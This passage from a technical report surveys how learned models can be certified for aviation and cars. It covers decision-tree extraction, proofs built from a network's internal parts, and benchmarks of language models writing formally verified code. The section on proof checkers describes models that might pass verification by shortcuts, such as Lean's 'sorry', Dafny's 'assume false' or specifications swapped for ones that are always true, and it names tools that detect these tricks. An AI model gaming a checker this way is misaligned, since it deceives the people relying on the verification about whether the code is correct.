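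Collins used this route for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. The company described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that new machine-learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes.

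The example is encouraging but easier than most. The function is at level D, where DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor traces from code to low-level requirements, so the standard did not require the links that a network breaks. Engineers can also compare the network with the older algorithm, which they could not do for a pedestrian detector.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described the properties it wants applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed system. They include expected error, confidence in the output, sensitivity to changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. For the learned clamp, the average error is 0.025 if inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 20. The output changes by 1 for each unit of input below 10 and by 0.01 above it. An engineer can measure these values without knowing how the network was trained.

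### ED-324 / ARP6983

The FAA and EASA take part in the committee that is writing a common standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International, an American engineering society, calls ARP6983. It would sit between the standards for whole aircraft systems and those for software and hardware, which would stay as they are. Developers would use it to go from a component's requirements to a trained and verified model, and then use DO-178C to implement that model. In the second step, the code traces to the model, which serves as the detailed design. The gap between the requirements and the weights remains, and learning assurance is meant to compensate for it.

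The first version covers only supervised learning with fixed models, at level C or below. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. At level C, DO-178C requires tests to run every statement, which is an easy requirement for a network to meet, as the matrix loop shows.

In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 and were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA had already worried that it might not be ready in time to support the agency's rules. The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model.

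The draft standard includes formal methods. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) announced a video in which two committee members, from Boeing and Collins, discuss how the standard uses these methods. How much weight authorities give to a proof about a network will depend on the final text and on whether they adopt it.

### Road vehicles and general safety standards

Carmakers work under ISO 26262, which resembles DO-178C in its use of traceable requirements, structural coverage and levels of risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it build an assurance argument, a structured case that links an AI system's safety requirements to evidence about its data, design, testing and use. As in aviation, the case for a learned component combines many kinds of evidence instead of relying on tracing requirements to each line of code. The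 aviation committee has yet to finish its AI standard.

The ISO/IEC 22440 drafts concern functional safety and AI in general. They build on a technical report from 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that sorts AI technology into three classes:

- In class I, existing safety standards are sufficient.
- In class II, they are not, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the necessary evidence.
- In class III, no known set of methods is enough.

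This classification depends on the evidence that engineers can produce for a technology, not simply on whether it is symbolic or learned. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed 22440 as a draft in June 2026 and highlighted an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix will matter to companies that use AI to write or check conventional software. EASA takes a similar approach to such tools in aviation. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but if they rely on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

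## Can a learned model be turned into, or made to produce, something with a formal semantics?

Engineers can copy a trained network's decisions into a decision tree, or have a language model write a program together with a proof that it is correct. Verifiers can then check the tree or the program, but the result does not apply to the original model. Proofs based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's parts compute, apply to the network itself, but so far they cover only small networks or narrow claims.

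### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to its inputs and ends each path with a decision. It can be written as nested `if` statements, so a verifier can go through every path.

The best-known method for extracting trees from learned controllers is VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018. It works in rounds:

1. Run the network on its task, and record each situation it meets and the action it takes.
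2. Train a tree to choose the same actions.
3. Run the tree. Its mistakes lead to situations the network never met, so record these too, with the action the network would have taken.
4. Train a new tree on all the records, and repeat.

VIPER gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action could do more harm. It uses scores like those in the ACAS Xu tables, and the weight is the best action's score minus the worst action's score. If the best action scores −1, the weight is 0.1 when the worst scores −1.1 and 199 when the worst scores −200.

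For a simplified version of the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes. A solver took less than five seconds to find a case in which the tree missed the ball. The researchers located the bad decision, added one question at the top of the tree, and proved that the repaired version never loses. Making such a repair by editing a network's weights would have been much harder.

The proof covers only the tree, because a tree can match a network on every recorded situation and still differ from it elsewhere. Suppose a network applies a car's brakes whenever 2v − p is positive, where v is the speed in metres per second and p is the gap to the car ahead in metres. If every recorded situation has a speed of 10 metres per second, the network brakes in those situations exactly when the gap is below 20 metres. A tree with the single question "is p less than 20?" matches it on all of them.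 A verifier can prove that the tree brakes whenever the gap is below 20 metres, but this is not true of the network. At 5 metres per second and a gap of 15 metres, 2v − p is −5, so the network does not brake.

Engineers can avoid the problem by installing the tree in place of the network, which is how VIPER is meant to be used. They could also keep the network and prove that it agrees with the tree on every input in some range, but this is a network verification problem with the usual difficulties. Safety Nets store corrections to get exact agreement, but only at grid points.

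Installing the tree may reduce performance. In 2023, Daniël Vos and Sicco Verwer calculated the best possible trees of a given size for several decision problems and found that trees trained by imitation did worse. A small tree cannot represent a complicated strategy, and training it to copy one may use up its few questions when a simpler strategy would have worked better. Engineers who can compute the best tree directly do not need the network.

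Trees also need inputs that mean something individually. The Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the picture on the screen. A tree that detects pedestrians in an image would have to test individual pixels, such as whether pixel 812 is brighter than 0.4, and no small set of such tests identifies a pedestrian.

### Proofs from a network's parts

Knowing how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea, which they called compact proofs, on 151 small transformers. Each had one layer and one attention head, and had learned to return the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so the researchers could run a network on all of them. This proved an average accuracy of about 99.9%.

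A shorter proof used knowledge of the network's mechanism. The attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the network copies the number with the most weight to the output. The proof groups the inputs by a few features, such as the largest number and the next largest. For each group, it calculates how much attention the smaller numbers could take from the largest in the worst case. If the output would still be right in that case, the proof counts every input in the group as correct. This proof took far less computation and guaranteed an accuracy of about 98%. Even shorter proofs, which also simplified the network's tables of weights, guaranteed about 83%.

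The networks were equally accurate in each case, and only the guarantee became weaker. Every simplification leaves a small error, and unless researchers understand its structure, they have to assume the worst case in their proof. If four parts of a network each contribute an error of at most 0.1, they must allow for a total error of 0.4, even if the errors usually cancel out. Gross and his co-authors identified this accumulation of errors as a major obstacle to proofs about larger models.

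#### Circuits

Interpretability researchers also look for circuits, which are small parts of a network that seem to account for a particular behaviour. They usually test a circuit by fixing the values of everything outside it and checking on sample inputs that the output hardly changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with proofs. A circuit C is input-robust if, for every input z in a continuous region,

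‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

Here f_G is the whole network, f_C is the circuit with everything outside it held at fixed values, and δ is the largest difference the researchers allow. To prove this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs, then use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs.

The learned clamp, y = x − 0.99 · ReLU(x − 10), illustrates the definition. If the circuit is the skip connection, with the ReLU's output fixed at 0, it computes y = x. This matches the network exactly for inputs from 0 to 10, but differs by up to 9.9 for inputs from 0 to 20. A claim that part of a network accounts for its behaviour is therefore true or false only for a stated region of inputs.

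Hadad and colleagues also define patching robustness, which requires the circuit to work whatever values the other parts take on inputs from the region. If the region is 0 to 20, the clamp's ReLU can output anything from 0 to 10. The circuit's answer for x = 5 then varies from −4.9 to 5, so the circuit fails the requirement for any small δ.

A small circuit is easier to understand, but "smallest" can mean several things. In one of their examples, a network combines six parts with exclusive or (⊕), and its output always equals its second input, x₂. The first five parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₁ ⊕ x₂, and the sixth always gives 0. The first three parts together give the right output, and removing any one of them makes it wrong. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves only the first part, which still gives the right output. A search that tries to remove one part at a time can therefore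 stop at three parts when one is enough. The number of proofs this search needs may still grow with the square of the number of parts, up to about a million for a network with 1,000 parts.

In experiments on image classifiers often used to test verifiers, circuits found by sampling could disagree with the network after extremely small changes to the input. The new method produced circuits proven to agree with the network throughout the region. These proofs only relate a circuit's arithmetic to that of the network it came from, so researchers still have to work out what the circuit does. Proofs about language models cover even less, such as GPT-2's choice of a single token.

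### A program with its proof

Engineers can have a language model generate a program and a proof, and use the program only if a checker accepts the proof. They do not have to trust the model or prove anything about it, because the validity of a proof does not depend on how it was produced.

The loop version of the clamp, which starts with y := x and subtracts 1 while y is above 10, shows how this works. The specification is y = min(x, 10), and a language model has to find an invariant that proves it:

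- If it suggests y ≤ 10, the verifier rejects the proof, because this is false before the loop when x is 13.
- If it suggests y ≤ x, the verifier accepts that the statement holds before the loop and after every pass. But when the loop stops, all that follows is that y is at most 10 and at most x, which does not establish the specification.
- If it suggests min(y, 10) = min(x, 10), the proof succeeds.

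A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make a wrong program pass. The model can therefore make many attempts, using the verifier's error messages to improve each one.

The checker still has to be sound. Lean has a kernel, a relatively small program that checks every step of a finished proof. Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) rely on a large automatic solver, and people normally accept its result without a separate proof to check.

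The model must also prove the right statement without using forbidden shortcuts. Lean's `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny's `assume false` makes anything provable. A model might also replace the specification with one that is always true. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) checks that the original specification is still present, searches for known shortcuts and runs Dafny. It then uses another language model to look for less obvious tricks, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true. This last check is useful, but a learned reviewer can miss things. Other researchers forbid the model to change anything except the proof and have Lean list every assumption the proof uses.

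### Success rates

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) define vericoding as generating verified code from a formal specification. They gave nine language models thousands of specifications, mostly for short functions. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language reached 68%, 31% and 18%.

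The tasks differed between the three languages, so these figures do not show which language is hardest. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives equivalent specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in all three. The order stayed the same, but the scores were much lower. Dafny's solver automates much of the proof. In Verus, programmers also have to follow Rust's memory rules, and in Lean they have to supply more of the proof steps.

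*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) provides 1,006 programming-competition problems for Rust and Verus. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, wrote a correct program for 97.5% of them and an adequate specification for 57.2%. It wrote an acceptable proof for only 13.8% when given both the program and the specification. It completed all three tasks together on 6.8% of the problems.

A few months later, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported far better results in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. They translated the specifications and programs into Lean and had Claude Opus 5.5 write the proofs. The model proved all 1,325 theorms for the benchmark's 1,007 problems (the number has changed slightly between versions). Half of the proofs took less than 3.4 minutes, and the run cost $1,792.

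Models have also become much better at solving short problems in Lean. The benchmark CLEVER asks a model to write a specification, a program and the necessary proofs, and in its original evaluation no system completed more than one of the 161 problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran newer models on it in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. GPT-5.4 wrote programs and proved them correct for 92% of the problems that the researchers judged to have sound specifications.

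| Study | Task | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Program and proof, mostly short functions, best of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Program and proof, 77 textbook algorithms, Gemini-3 Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| Xie and colleagues | Proof only, competition problems, GPT-5.5, one attempt | – | 14% | – |
| Sosso and colleagues | Program and proof, 78 short problems, GPT-5.4 | – | – | 92% |
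| Breen and colleagues | Program and proof, 250 competition problems, up to 20 attempts | 56% | – | – |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Proof only, competition problems, Claude Opus 5.5, repeated attempts | – | 49 of 50 | 100% |

Part of the improvement comes from letting the models try again. On the 250 Dafny problems of Breen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 11.6% with a single attempt, while their system succeeded on 56.4% with repeated corrections. The Verus result in the last row is for the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. Claude solved 18 of them on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts.

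The 100% result comes from Asymptotic, the company that makes the verifier, so it warrants some caution. Its translation of Rust into Lean has no correctness proof, although it gave the same outputs as the original programs in all 19,555 tests. The researchers also had to restate the specifications. Test suites confirmed 658 restatements, and agents reviewed others individually, but for 178 the researchers relied on a sample of 40. For the Verus experiment, the published proofs were already online when Claude Opus 5.5 appeared, so they may have been in its training data, but nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems.

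Still, an independent checker accepted every proof, and most of the model's mistakes could only have wasted time. If these results hold up, finding proofs is no longer the main difficulty for short programs with a given specification. They are much weaker evidence about large programs. The seL4 proof covers thousands of lines of interacting code, and its developers had to decide what the whole kernel should do before anyone could prove that it did so.

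### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

The same method applies to theorems that are not about programs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Many have proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors and promised to correct them.

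Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. It adds that, according to a company representative, OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification.

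A proof checker such as Lean catches sign errors. If a proof needs a ≤ b and the author has shown only −a ≤ −b, which means a ≥ b, Lean rejects the step. In a manuscript written in ordinary mathematical prose, a human expert has to notice the error, and when hundreds of manuscripts arrive at once, few experts are available to check each one.

Mathematicians still have to judge whether a result with a Lean proof is new or important, and whether the formal theorem is the one the manuscript claims. A reader can check the theorem without believing OpenAI's account of how the model proved it, but the proof doesn't show whether that account is true. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one go as unverified until others can use the model and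 repeat the results.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A checker checks a proof against a formal statement, but the user usually starts with a request in ordinary language. An error in translating the request into a formal statement can lead to a valid proof of something the user didn't ask for. Such errors are common even in published benchmarks.

#### Empty and weak specifications

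In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat a published method for generating Dafny programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, the part of a specification that states what must be true when the program ends. For those programs, Dafny checked properties such as whether they terminate, but had no general statement of the right answer to prove. The method included expected answers for some examples, but Dafny assumed them during verification rather than proving them.

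Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. Some of the other 98.1% may still have had meaningful postconditions written directly into the program. But a headline figure of 99.1% "verified" would badly mislead anyone who took it to mean "proved to give the right answer".

A postcondition can also be present but too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest of a list of non-negative numbers, but its specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies this specification, even though the right answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7. Vempaty and colleagues found signs of such problems in their own system, which does require a link to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the system's verified programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications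 are the most likely cause, but faulty tests or translation tools could explain some of the failures.

Testing can reveal weak specifications before anyone tries to prove that a program meets them. Xie and colleagues turned postconditions into small programs and ran them on outputs they knew to be wrong. In one problem, a function must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The original postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as positions. The tests found 60 incomplete postconditions in the benchmark, although human experts had already reviewed the specifications. About 15% of the postconditions could not be tested, in some cases because they made claims about infinitely many values.

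Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of the programs that passed in their benchmark. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that were badly translated from another language. The models had solved these tasks correctly as written, but the tasks were not what the researchers had intended.

#### Wrong specifications

The highest error rate was in CLEVER, whose human-written specifications were supposed to define the right answers. Sosso and colleagues used language models to look for mistakes in them and found that 80 of 161 were arguably wrong. They reported these findings to CLEVER's creators, who accepted all of them.

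In 48 of these cases, the mistake lay in how the author had written the idea in Lean. A common one was to use "and" where "implies" was needed. Consider a requirement for the clamp:

for every x, x > 10 ⇒ y = 10

If "and" replaces the arrow, the formula becomes "for every x, x > 10 and y = 10". This is false for x = 7 whatever the program does, so no program can satisfy it. In other cases, the author had misread the description or left out a condition.

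Attempting a proof eventually exposes an impossible specification, but it often misses a weak one. On many of the flawed problems, the models produced a program and a valid proof without reporting any error; Claude Opus 4.6 did this 34 times. Comparing the official specification with one that a model had written independently from the same description revealed far more of the errors.

CLEVER scores a model's specification by asking for a proof that it is equivalent to the official one. With P for one specification and Q for the other, the theorem says that any program f satisfies P on all inputs exactly when it satisfies Q on all inputs:

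∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ⇔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

This equivalence is true whenever no program can satisfy either specification, because both sides are then always false, even if the specifications are unrelated. For example, P could require f(x) to be both greater and less than x, while Q requires f(x) to equal both 1 and 2. Two of the equivalences that Claude proved were empty in this way. One remedy is to require an example program that provably meets each specification.

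For 13 more problems, the official specification was sound, but the description also allowed another reasonable interpretation. The interpretations most often differed on unusual inputs, such as an empty list. No proof can show which interpretation the user meant. Two other problems depended on open questions in mathematics, one of them about the halving-and-tripling loop.

#### Requirements nobody wrote down

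A specification can be correct and still omit something the user needs. Breen and colleagues converted their verified Dafny programs to Python and ran them on the original competition's tests. Of the 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems, 38 passed. None of the others gave a wrong answer, but 83 took too long and 6 used too much memory. The specifications did not cover speed, and slow programs are often easier to prove correct. The conversion to Python also caused some of the delay.

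Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap between the algorithm they asked for and the one the model wrote. If the specification requires only that a list end up sorted, a program can satisfy it with a slow method such as bubble sort even when the request was for merge sort. In Dafny, 56% of Gemini-3 Flash's solutions passed the verifier, but only 40% also passed a language model's check that they used the right algorithm and no forbidden shortcuts. The 40% figure is less certain because it relies on a language model's judgment.

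#### The C function in Python

Translating a program does not avoid these problems, even though the original program already has an exact meaning. In a test by Trail of Bits, three models kept `return n + 1` unchanged when translating from C to Python. If C integers have 32 bits, the largest is 2,147,483,647. For that input, Python returns 2,147,483,648, but the C standard does not define the result.

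A verifier could check the translation, but someone must first state what counts as correct. There are several possibilities:

- **The functions agree wherever C defines a result.** The Python version satisfies this.
- **The result always fits in 32 bits.** The Python version fails for the largest input.
- **The result wraps round to −2,147,483,648, as it did in the compiled program.** The Python version fails for the same input.

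The first standard resembles CompCert's theorem, which also doesn't cover programs with undefined behaviour. By that standard, the three models translated the function correctly. But if other code relies on the number wrapping round, the Python version will break that code.

Trail of Bits points out that nobody can translate the function exactly without knowing what its developer expected to happen at the limit. The developer may have known that n would never be that large, or may have inspected the compiled code and relied on its behaviour. The C source does not record which. A more capable model could detect the gap and flag it for the developer, but being better at finding proofs would not supply the answer.

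### Tasks without a formal statement

Verified code generation also leaves out every task for which nobody can write an adequate specification, such as detecting pedestrians. *Beyond Statistical Learning* calls for learning methods that are correct on all inputs, but accepts that this is impossible when only data define the solution, as in image or speech recognition.

The same is true of much of what people ask chatbots to do. A program can check that a summary of a contract has fewer than 200 words and that every quoted passage appears in the contract, but not that the summary includes what matters to the reader.

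Some tasks have a clear specification but do not suit the current tools. Xie and colleagues left out problems that need floating-point numbers or certain data structures, such as priority queues, because Verus did not support them. Most of the benchmark problems involve a single function, while ordinary software has many parts that people change repeatedly.

The method can also be too slow. A checker prevents the use of an unproved program, but it does not ensure that the model will find a proof. A company developing a file-compression program can wait or give the problem to a human expert, but a car that must decide within a tenth of a second whether to brake does not have three minutes to find a proof, so its engineers must verify its controller in advance.
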